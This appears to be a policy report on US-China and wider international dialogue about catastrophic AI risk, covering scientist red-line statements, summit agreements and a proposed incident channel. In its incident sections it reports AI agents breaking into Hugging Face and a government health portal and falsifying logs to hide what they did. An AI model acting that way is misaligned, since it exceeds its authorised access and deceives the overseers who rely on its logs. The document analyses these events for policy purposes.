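| More dangerous pathogens | Approval or registration, whoever pays | No federal funding | General safety laws, whoever pays |
| Mirror bacteria | No specific ban; expert ethics review would probably apply | No federal funding | No specific ban; Britain's main research funder lists mirror biology as a misuse risk |

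China adopted its strictest rules on embryos and laboratories after scandals and accidents, and the pandemic greatly strengthened the case for the American funding ban. AI has followed this pattern less closely, since the EU wrote its AI Act and China's standards committee named loss of control as a risk before AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026. Mirror bacteria are the clearest exception, because governments began to respond while the danger was still hypothetical.

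Scientists were ahead of governments in addressing the risks of mirror bacteria and AI, but not those of gene-edited babies, which several European countries had outlawed decades before they were possible. Scientists were too divided over dangerous pathogens to lead. Nationality explains these divisions poorly. Some Chinese scientists signed the warning about mirror bacteria and some questioned how broadly it should apply, while the fiercest disputes over gain-of-function research were among Americans. Scientists' own research often seems to explain their positions better, although some who signed the mirror bacteria warning gave up one of their own research goals.

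Economic differences help explain why the same US administration banned funding for a class of biology experiments but refused to slow down AI. Few companies expected to profit from a more contagious flu virus or a mirror bacterium, whereas AI companies have invested hundreds of billions of dollars in more capable models. The federal government also pays for much of the country's academic biology and can stop an experiment by withholding a grant. A similar ban on federal funding would barely affect the companies that build frontier AI, because their money comes from private investors.

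## Dialogue between scientists across borders

Since 2023, scientists from China and the West have met five times to discuss how AI could cause a catastrophe, and have signed a joint statement each time. Governments and companies have done little of what the scientists asked for. At the 2024 meeting in Beijing, participants wrote that cooperation between scientists and governments had helped to avert "thermonuclear catastrophe" in the Cold War. The record of the Cold War talks is more mixed than this comparison implies.

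### Scientists and nuclear weapons

In July 1957, 22 people from ten countries, nearly all of them scientists, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons. Three were Soviet, and Zhou Peiyuan of Peking University came from China. Admirers credit the Pugwash conferences with helping to bring about the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests, the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, and the conventions against biological and chemical weapons. The organisation and one of its founders, the physicist Joseph Rotblat, shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

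There is good evidence that ideas from the conferences reached governments. In 1962 American and Soviet participants proposed using sealed earthquake detectors, known as black boxes, to catch secret underground tests. Within months the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to accept three of them on Soviet territory. But the two governments could not agree on inspections, and the 1963 treaty left underground tests legal.

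Pugwash may have had more effect on missile defence. American scientists spent years telling Soviet colleagues that a defence against missiles would only prompt the other side to build more missiles. Soviet leaders rejected this argument in 1967 but signed a treaty consistent with it in 1972. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that the scientists had a real influence on this change. But the defences were expensive and worked poorly, so Soviet leaders had other reasons to limit them. The world's stock of nuclear warheads still grew about tenfold between 1957 and the mid-1980s.

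Chinese scientists stopped attending the Pugwash conferences in the early 1960s and returned in the 1980s. In 1988 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences began regular meetings with a group of Chinese arms-control scientists. Participants say this exchange helped create a community of specialists in China and prepare the country to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. Most of the evidence is their own testimony, and China continued testing until two months before it signed. A more tangible result was an English-Chinese glossary of about 1,000 nuclear terms, which the two sides published in 2008.

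### Five meetings on AI

Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) at Ditchley Park in October 2023. The participants published their statement on 31 October, the day before the British government's AI summit. They wanted compulsory registration and audits for advanced AI systems, procedures for shutting them down immediately, and an international regulator. Bengio said that developers should show that their approach is safe before training a system, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.

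The group also asked developers to spend about a third of their AI research budgets on safety. But a company could reach that share by relabelling what it already does, such as training its models to follow instructions, as safety work.

The second meeting took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. It produced the IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which asks governments to prohibit AI that can copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, deceive its creators, help to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out serious cyber attacks. On the second day the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, but this is the organisers' account, and the officials may simply have been polite.

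In Venice that September, the group called AI safety a "global public good" and discussed how states could enforce the red lines. Developers would have to show their national authorities that a system would not cross them. An international body would help countries coordinate, and states could refuse market access to companies that ignored global standards, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The signatories also wanted more research on verification, ways to check whether a developer or a state is telling the truth about its systems. This may have been their most useful request, since neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to accept limits that the other could secretly break.

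The fourth meeting, held in Shanghai in July 2025, was mainly about deception. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that earlier statements treated most of the dangers as future risks, whereas this one said that some existing systems already undermined their creators' efforts to control them. The signatories also redefined red lines, seeking limits on what systems do, whereas the Beijing text would have banned systems with dangerous abilities. A very capable model that never misbehaved could break the Beijing rule without breaking the Shanghai one. Limits on behaviour restrict developers less, but a test before release may not reveal what a deceptive model will do afterwards.

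After the meeting, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who had signed the statement, told officials at China's science ministry that AI must remain under human control. He also met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo, but the official accounts don't specify which risks they discussed.

The most recent meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, according to Tsinghua University. This time the participants concentrated on criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors. They predicted that within a year people with very few resources would be able to carry out some kinds of cyber attack that previously only states could. The break-ins by AI agents that summer aren't enough to confirm or refute this prediction, because those agents belonged to leading developers.

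The London signatories wanted governments and developers to jointly set thresholds for dangerous cyber abilities. Crossing a threshold would trigger testing and delay a model's release. They wanted the thresholds in a legal agreement because they no longer thought voluntary promises were enough. They also asked for compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, and suggested removing the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data of open-weight models, since users can strip out safeguards that developers add later. Loss of control appears only near the end of the statement, as one of the dangers to prepare for next.

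### What governments and companies did next

The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, writes in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* that statements from unofficial talks have informed later official negotiations. This is plausible, but the dates often make it hard to prove. The Ditchley statement came out the day before governments signed the Bletchley declaration, too late to have much effect on it. According to *The State of AI Safety in China*, Premier Li Qiang spoke about red lines for AI at Davos in January 2024, two months before the Beijing meeting.

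No leading developer has publicly committed a third of its research budget to safety. OpenAI made a somewhat similar promise in July 2023, before the Ditchley meeting, when it pledged a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to research on controlling superintelligence. It disbanded the team responsible for that research less than a year later.

A company may fail to keep its promises even when its leaders sign international statements. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed the Beijing statement in March 2024, and the company's chief scientist signed the Venice statement that September. AI Frontiers found that Zhipu was among the companies that had not kept the promises they made at Seoul between the two meetings.

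The dialogues seem to have had more influence on researchers. The risk framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory published in July 2025 sets red lines for cyber attacks and for biological and chemical weapons, and also covers self-replication and deception. Two of the laboratory's scientists had signed the Venice statement ten months earlier. The 2024 Chinese paper claimed that AI models had passed the "self-replicating red line", and its lead author, Pan Xudong of Fudan University, later signed the Shanghai statement. The shared authors and wording make direct influence likely, although other scientists were also discussing red lines.

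Some of the same scientists have also published together. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* reports that Yao and Xue Lan wrote a paper on extreme AI risks with Bengio, Hinton and Russell, published in May 2024.

### How many dialogues there are

Concordia AI counted eight unofficial or partly official dialogues on AI between China and Western countries from 2022 to May 2024, two of which focused on frontier safety. It counted each series once, however often it met, so all five IDAIS meetings would add only one to the total. There were more than 40 dialogues on all subjects between China and the United States alone. Most participants in the AI dialogues were specialists in foreign policy or defence, and few were scientists, company staff or biosecurity experts.

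The count is now old, and several later meetings suggest that AI has become a more common topic. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *NCUSCR Conducts U.S.-China Strategic Security Dialogue and Meetings with Senior Chinese Officials* (2025) describes the 15th annual round of a security dialogue between former officials and experts. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reports that AI was also on the agenda of a separate Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing in August 2026. Neither meeting was mainly about catastrophic risk, so an up-to-date count would need to separate dialogues like these from the few that focus on it.

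Some smaller meetings have covered frontier AI safety. In July 2025, Concordia, the Carnegie Endowment and institutes at Oxford and Tsinghua held a workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. Its rules forbade participants to reveal who had said what. This encourages frank discussion but prevents outsiders from judging whether the workshop achieved anything.

### How experts write the International AI Safety Report

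Governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* to summarise the science of AI risk. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated one member of an advisory panel. Bengio and colleagues write that more than 100 experts contributed and had full discretion over the content. The panel can therefore advise, but governments cannot veto any of the text. Nominating a panel member does not mean that a country endorses any policy.

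Unlike the AI report, the UN climate panel's reports have a summary that governments approve line by line. This is slow and can weaken the wording, but it makes the findings harder for governments to reject later. The AI report can keep up better with a fast-moving field, but governments may find it easier to ignore.

China takes part at several levels. It nominated a panel member, Yao and Zhang Yaqin were advisers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia among its writers. Writers from different countries don't have to agree on how likely a catastrophe is. When the interim edition appeared in 2024, the UK government noted that experts disagreed about the likelihood of AI-enabled terrorism or loss of control over AI, and even about what current AI could do.

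The state newspaper China Daily highlighted the 2026 edition's references to Chinese models, a Chinese governance framework and the safety pledge by 17 Chinese companies. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank, cited the report in May 2026 to argue that managing AI risk had become a global issue. According to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the think tank also warned that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear and biological crises. Chinese analysts can probably cite an international report more safely than they can cite an American campaign group, which is one reason to have Chinese contributors.

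Singapore runs a similar exercise to identify what scientists should study next. More than 100 experts from 11 countries contributed to its first list of research priorities in 2025, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. The edition that the Singapore AI Safety Institute published in July 2026 includes methods for assessing the risk of losing control of AI.

### Obstacles to cooperation

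Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Zeng Yi and three colleagues took an optimistic view in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020). They argued that people often underestimate how much of the distrust between East Asia and the West comes from misunderstandings rather than real disagreements about values. For example, Western articles often wrongly described China's social credit system as a single score for every citizen. They also argued that people can agree on practical rules without agreeing on the principles behind them. They recommended translating important documents, exchanging young researchers and alternating conferences between continents.

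Chinese and Western scientists have since used the dialogues to agree on a practical rule, that AI should not help anyone build a biological weapon. They did so without first settling their differences over free speech or democracy. But better understanding won't remove every obstacle. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to keep them from China, and Chinese officials already understand this.

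Misunderstanding makes the dispute over chips worse. At an unofficial dialogue on the digital economy in October 2025, Chinese participants described Beijing's controls on rare earths as a response to American chip controls. According to the participants' joint memorandum (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2026), the aims of each government's measures had been hard to assess. Export controls may also affect who attends such dialogues. Three leaders of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence signed the IDAIS statement in Beijing and two signed in Venice. Nobody from the academy signed in Shanghai, four months after Washington put the academy on a trade blacklist. The academy may have had other reasons, such as a rival laboratory's role as co-host.

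Visas are a more practical problem. Since 2020 the United States has barred some Chinese graduate students and researchers whose institutions it links to the Chinese military. In 2025 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, added a second site in Mexico City, partly because some participants had trouble getting American visas. IDAIS has never met in the United States. Language is also a problem. The Chinese word *anquan*, for example, can mean either "safety" or "security". IDAIS publishes its statements in English and Chinese, but AI specialists still lack a widely accepted joint glossary like the one for nuclear terms. Participants in a 2026 discussion at Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance talked about the importance of a shared vocabulary, among other topics.

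Researchers may also fear suspicion at home. Under the China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, the US Justice Department prosecuted several scientists over their links with China, and some of the cases collapsed. A young American researcher could reasonably conclude that a workshop in Beijing was not worth the risk. Chinese participants have to consider how their own authorities will view close ties with foreigners. According to Tsinghua CISS, mutual distrust has begun to spread into AI security. American officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese models, while a Chinese government database listed an alleged backdoor in one of Anthropic's products.

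These pressures may be one reason the same people keep meeting. The table is based on the signatory lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

| Statement | Signatories | Working in mainland China | Had signed an earlier statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | 19 | 4 | – |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 24 | 13 | 11 |
| Venice, September 2024 | 31 | 11 | 16 |
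| Shanghai, July 2025 | 32 | 15 | 21 |

Fifty-eight people signed at least one of the four statements, and six signed all of them. About half of the signatories in Beijing and Venice had signed an earlier one, compared with two-thirds in Shanghai. Regular participants get to know each other and can disagree more openly, but a consensus among people who already agree is weak evidence of what other scientists think. Several of the central figures are also old, with Yao and Hinton both about 80. There are exchanges for younger people, such as an AI programme that brought Yale students to Renmin University in March 2026 (CGTN, 2026), but they are much lower-level than the meetings at which scientists brief ministers.

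### Whether unofficial talks help a rival

One objection is that the talks make China's government look responsible while requiring little of it. Officials can welcome a statement on red lines and be photographed with Nobel laureates without restricting any models. Chinese participants often hold state posts, so they are unlikely to criticise Beijing in public. The two sides may also agree on wording but not on substance. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) argues that Chinese regulators still care mostly about controlling information and that proposals about loss of control are unlikely to get far in China. It expects more from cooperation against criminals and terrorists, which the London statement emphasises.

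China's regulators had shown more interest in loss of control than this suggests, since they had already issued rules on AI agents. But the advice about where to begin seems sound. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said planned official talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The London meeting had taken place a month earlier, but new models with strong hacking abilities had independently given both governments reason to worry.

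Some Chinese experts worry that Washington will use safety talks to set the rules. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants China and the United States to exchange incident reports and methods for testing models. But she says China would not accept a passive role in a system that the United States alone had defined.

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University have held unofficial talks on AI and national security for seven years. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), David Edelman, an American participant and former official, says the talks rest on mutual interest and that the two governments do not trust each other. He tells sceptics that officials rarely have time for a hundred hours of discussion on one subject, and that private experts can look for possible agreements, which governments can disown if they dislike them. This is a good argument for trying out ideas, but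 governments can also ignore the results.

The risk of informing a rival depends on what the experts discuss. Explaining why a laboratory should test whether its model can help someone make a pathogen reveals little that is not already public, but showing which instructions defeated a model's safeguards could help an attacker. Organisers can reduce this danger by keeping unpublished methods off the agenda. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) also publishes its statements, so anyone can see what the participants agreed.

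The nuclear talks also show how quickly such contacts can end. In the 1990s American and Chinese weapons laboratories worked together to protect nuclear materials from theft. The programme stopped at the end of the decade, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. No public evidence showed that the designs had leaked through the programme.

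## Talks between governments

In November 2023 China, the United States, Britain, the EU and others signed a declaration that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm. Three years later the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they had set no joint limits on what companies may build.

| Date | Who met | What they agreed | Published record |
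|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, Bletchley Park | To study the risks of frontier AI together | One joint declaration |
| 15 November 2023 | Biden and Xi, California | To hold government talks on AI | Separate statements |
| 14 May 2024 | American and Chinese officials, Geneva | Nothing specific | Separate statements |
| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi, Lima | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Separate statements that match on this point |
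| May 2026 | Trump and Xi, Beijing | To start a government dialogue on AI | Chinese announcement and remarks by Bessent |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi, Washington | A dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Separate statements that use different terms |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi, Shenzhen | Humans should be involved in major military decisions | Bessent's account only |

### The AI summits

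The Bletchley Declaration contains no enforceable promises. Its signatories agreed to study the risks together and to develop policies that could differ by country, which made it easier for rivals to sign. China, represented by Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, signed the declaration. But the main practical response to the risks, a plan for governments to test new models before release, came from a smaller meeting on the second day that did not include China.

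Later summits focused less on catastrophe. In Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks, such as models that evade human oversight. China attended but did not sign. In Paris in February 2025, China and about 60 others signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, while the United States and Britain refused. The British government said the text did not adequately address national security or give enough practical clarity on global governance. The statement was mostly about other subjects, so signing it is weak evidence of how seriously a government takes extreme risks. India's summit in February 2026 focused more on economic development and access to AI.

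### Why the Geneva talks disappointed

Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco, according to Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023). Officials met six months later, for only one day. The United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks from advanced models. China sent a delegation led by a diplomat responsible for North American affairs, and in its public account of the meeting, Beijing complained about American restrictions on its AI industry. Washington had said beforehand that it would not negotiate over export controls.

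The two delegations had therefore prepared for different discussions. An American expert could explain how to test whether a model helps someone make a pathogen, but a Chinese diplomat could offer little in return. The diplomat could argue about chips, but the Americans had no authority to bargain over them. China did, however, also send officials from its science and industry ministries. Beijing may also have doubted American motives, because the United States wanted frank discussion of Chinese models while trying to slow their development.

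No second round followed the Geneva meeting. Concordia AI describes a two-year freeze in direct talks on AI safety, but credits the meeting with producing the understanding on nuclear weapons that November. The meeting may have helped, though American officials had publicly urged China to make the same promise beforehand.

### Human control of weapons

The Lima understanding covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system that analyses radar and satellite data could still wrongly report an incoming attack. A president with ten minutes to respond would formally control the decision, but might be unable to check whether the report was correct.

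The understanding that Bessent announced after the Shenzhen summit covers much more, but is less precise. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". These are different standards. Some warships carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles because a sailor would react too slowly. Using such a gun in this way would break the first standard, but probably not the second.

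Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether an officer could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. It also notes that China's account of the meeting mentions human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems. The White House had not published an account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared shortly after the summit. The Lima understanding is narrower but more solid, since both governments put it in writing.

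### The agreements of 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI. China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement the following week, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had called for a "race to the top" on safety. Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they did not begin until September.

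When the talks did begin, they were part of the trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two sides discussed AI during their eighth round of economic consultations. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the discussion. Both are far more senior than the officials who met in Geneva and can take a proposal directly to their presidents. But neither is an AI specialist, and a quarrel over tariffs could now hold up talks on safety. The tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

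The presidents approved the results at their Washington summit a few days later. The Chinese and American texts agree on the main points: a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of the technology, another meeting by or in November, and a channel for incidents. They use different names for the technology. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that China's foreign ministry wrote of a "China-US AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The White House used "super intelligence", or "SI", in both places and claimed that the two sides had agreed on the term. Reuters reported that Beijing valued Washington's use of the term, which falls short of agreeing to it.

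Read literally, the American text would create a channel that did not cover break-ins like those of 2026, because no superintelligence in the researchers' sense was behind them. Both governments evidently mean AI in general, so the difference poses little immediate risk, but a technical agreement would need one definition. Neither text specifies which events count as incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

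A person involved in China's negotiations said that time had been very short in September and that the two sides planned to deal with specific problems in November, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. 聯合新聞網, a Taiwanese news site, gave 27 November as the confirmed date in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether the session took place then or what it produced. The presidents' meeting in Shenzhen was a separate event, so the understanding on military AI does not show that the dialogue met.

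### Why the governments wanted an incident channel

During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. VOA reported that the agents falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health data portal.

A government that discovers such an intruder in a power grid or military network cannot easily tell a malfunction from an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, wrote that it was unclear how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The victim could retaliate before anyone has found the cause.

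The Hugging Face case also shows the limits of a hotline. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report. If the target had been a group of Chinese hospitals, for a week Beijing would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders while Washington could honestly have said that it knew nothing about them. Saying so over a hotline might have bought some time, but it would have done little to reassure Beijing.

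### What the channel would need

Paul Triolo, who specialises in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their own major AI companies to report serious incidents. Neither has a complete reporting system. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, but normally allows them 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. China's general cybersecurity rules require operators to report serious incidents within hours. Those rules would probably cover a break-in, but perhaps not a model that deceived its testers in a laboratory without causing damage.

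The governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyber attack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in would clearly meet a standard like Triolo's if it crossed a border, but might not meet Chan's. A low threshold produces more notices about minor events and may reveal weaknesses that companies want to keep secret, while a high one might delay the first notice until after people had died.

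One solution is to grade incidents. 玉渊谭天 wants China and the United States to define "major risk" and severe loss of control, then decide which events to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if a government fails to comply. Experts from both countries had already discussed grades of risk in Dubai in November 2025, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). Melanie Sisson of Brookings would separate accidents and unexpected behaviour in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks both countries' leaders should be told quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

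Sisson's distinction matters because a government will not announce its own attack. Governments could use the channel to warn each other about accidents and criminals, but a state could also use it to blame a runaway agent for its own deliberate intrusion. Sharing the agent's logs would help expose such a lie only if the logs were reliable, and the agents at Hugging Face had tried to falsify theirs.

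The channel would also need people to run it, and Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, either at existing safety institutions or at new regulators. The existing institutions look unready, since CnAISDA had no dedicated staff in 2025 and the American testing centre was losing senior officials in late 2026. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow opened in 1988 offer a better model than the "red telephone". They worked around the clock and exchanged routine notices, including advance warning of missile tests, which kept the staff in practice. An emergency line that nobody uses may fail when it is needed. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

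### What Chinese experts propose

Concordia AI collected several proposals that Chinese specialists published around the May summit. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's security studies centre considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic. She wants narrow cooperation on shared risks, including technical exchanges on safety tests, work on common terms, and exercises in which the two sides respond to an imagined AI incident together or in parallel. The exercises may be the most useful for the incident channel, because they would show whether a notice reached the right person and whether that person understood it.

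Her Tsinghua colleague Sun Chenghao wants to build on the understanding about nuclear weapons by having other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, join it and having the two original parties agree on detailed methods for assessing risk. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and would rather negotiate mutually acceptable red lines. Britain, France and the United States promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, so Russia would be the most important addition. The Shenzhen summit may have provided an opening. In a declaration there, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

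Cai Cuihong of Fudan University puts more emphasis on the conditions for cooperation. She says exchanges must be reciprocal and talks should keep to high-risk matters such as cyber attacks, autonomous systems that escape control, and AI in nuclear command. She also warns against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models, cloud services or the movement of researchers. This condition would rule out some measures that American officials consider safety policy, so the disagreement over chips could return as a disagreement over AI security.

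The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) argues that only China and the United States have the resources and influence to create an effective international framework. Cai says AI governance must not become a closed club and must include developing countries. The two positions are compatible if China and the United States draft rules that other countries can later change, but the important choices may be made before small countries have a say.

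None of these proposals would directly require a company to do anything before it releases a model. In the Chinese business outlet Caixin on 24 November, Gilad Abiri suggested that the dialogue should next cover developers' duties before release. Bessent's planned exchange of testing methods also concerns the period before release. The United States and China would find it easier to agree on a list of tests than on which results should stop a release, because Trump opposes new restrictions and China has its own approval system.

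### Supporters and sceptics in Washington

American supporters of the talks have modest expectations. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November, but thought a small agreement could become a foundation for more. Talks might help even without a treaty, because either government could act on what it learned.

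Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that current relations allow. The United States leads in AI, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so neither wants to slow down. He still sees some value in dialogue for understanding the risks and building confidence. Chan thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely in the foreseeable future. He adds that Trump's belief in an American lead makes him more willing to approve talks. If Chan is right, a much stronger Chinese model could weaken support for the dialogue just as the danger from Chinese AI increased.

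Events in November support part of the sceptics' case. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips. Mint reports that Bessent's department wrote the rule with the National Security Council. Bessent, who leads the AI dialogue, therefore also helps direct the policy that China complained about in Geneva. Beijing objected to the rule, but Xi still told Trump that the two countries should strengthen communication on AI risk, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). This is some evidence that the talks can survive a dispute over chips, though the dispute was only days old.

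Trump combines both attitudes. After returning to Washington, he said that the two countries could establish safeguards together, but also that "Whoever wins SI wins". Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar quoted by Global Times, concludes that Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. These aims are compatible when dealing with incidents, since warning China about a runaway agent barely reduces the American lead. They will be much harder to reconcile if safety ever requires both countries to delay their best models.

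### European channels and the Shanghai organisation

European governments also hold their own talks with Beijing. In May 2024, a week before the Geneva meeting, France and China issued a joint declaration on AI and its governance. The EU's high-level digital dialogue with China has covered AI along with data, product safety and other commercial matters. Britain held a dialogue with China specifically on AI in Beijing on 20 May 2025. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the head of the ministry's arms control department co-chaired the meeting, and China's internet regulator and its science and industry ministries took part. The meeting therefore included the diplomats and technology officials who would be needed for detailed work on AI risk.

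The EU legally requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. Its code of practice sets deadlines by type of harm, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. The United States and China could set deadlines for notifying each other in the same way, though two days would be slow for an attack in progress.

China also wants a wider organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters, and Xi welcomed it in his speech in Shanghai a year later. Chinese officials said it would help countries cooperate on innovation, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and coordinate governance better. Such a body could give developing countries a voice that the US–China dialogue does not, but its stated purposes concern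 access to AI more than testing dangerous models or responding to incidents. European governments that join might influence its standards, but they would also be supporting a Chinese-led alternative to the UN's panel and dialogue on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025.

A channel between Washington and Beijing would do little for other countries attacked by AI agents. Australia agreed in November 2026 to hold a dialogue with China on AI safety, governance and applications, according to 聯合新聞網's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制 將針對安全、治理和應用交換意見*. That dialogue would not have helped Australia with the agent that entered its health data portal, which belonged to OpenAI, an American company. If a Chinese agent broke into a hospital in France or Germany, European officials would need their own contact in Beijing who could find the developer and get the agent stopped.
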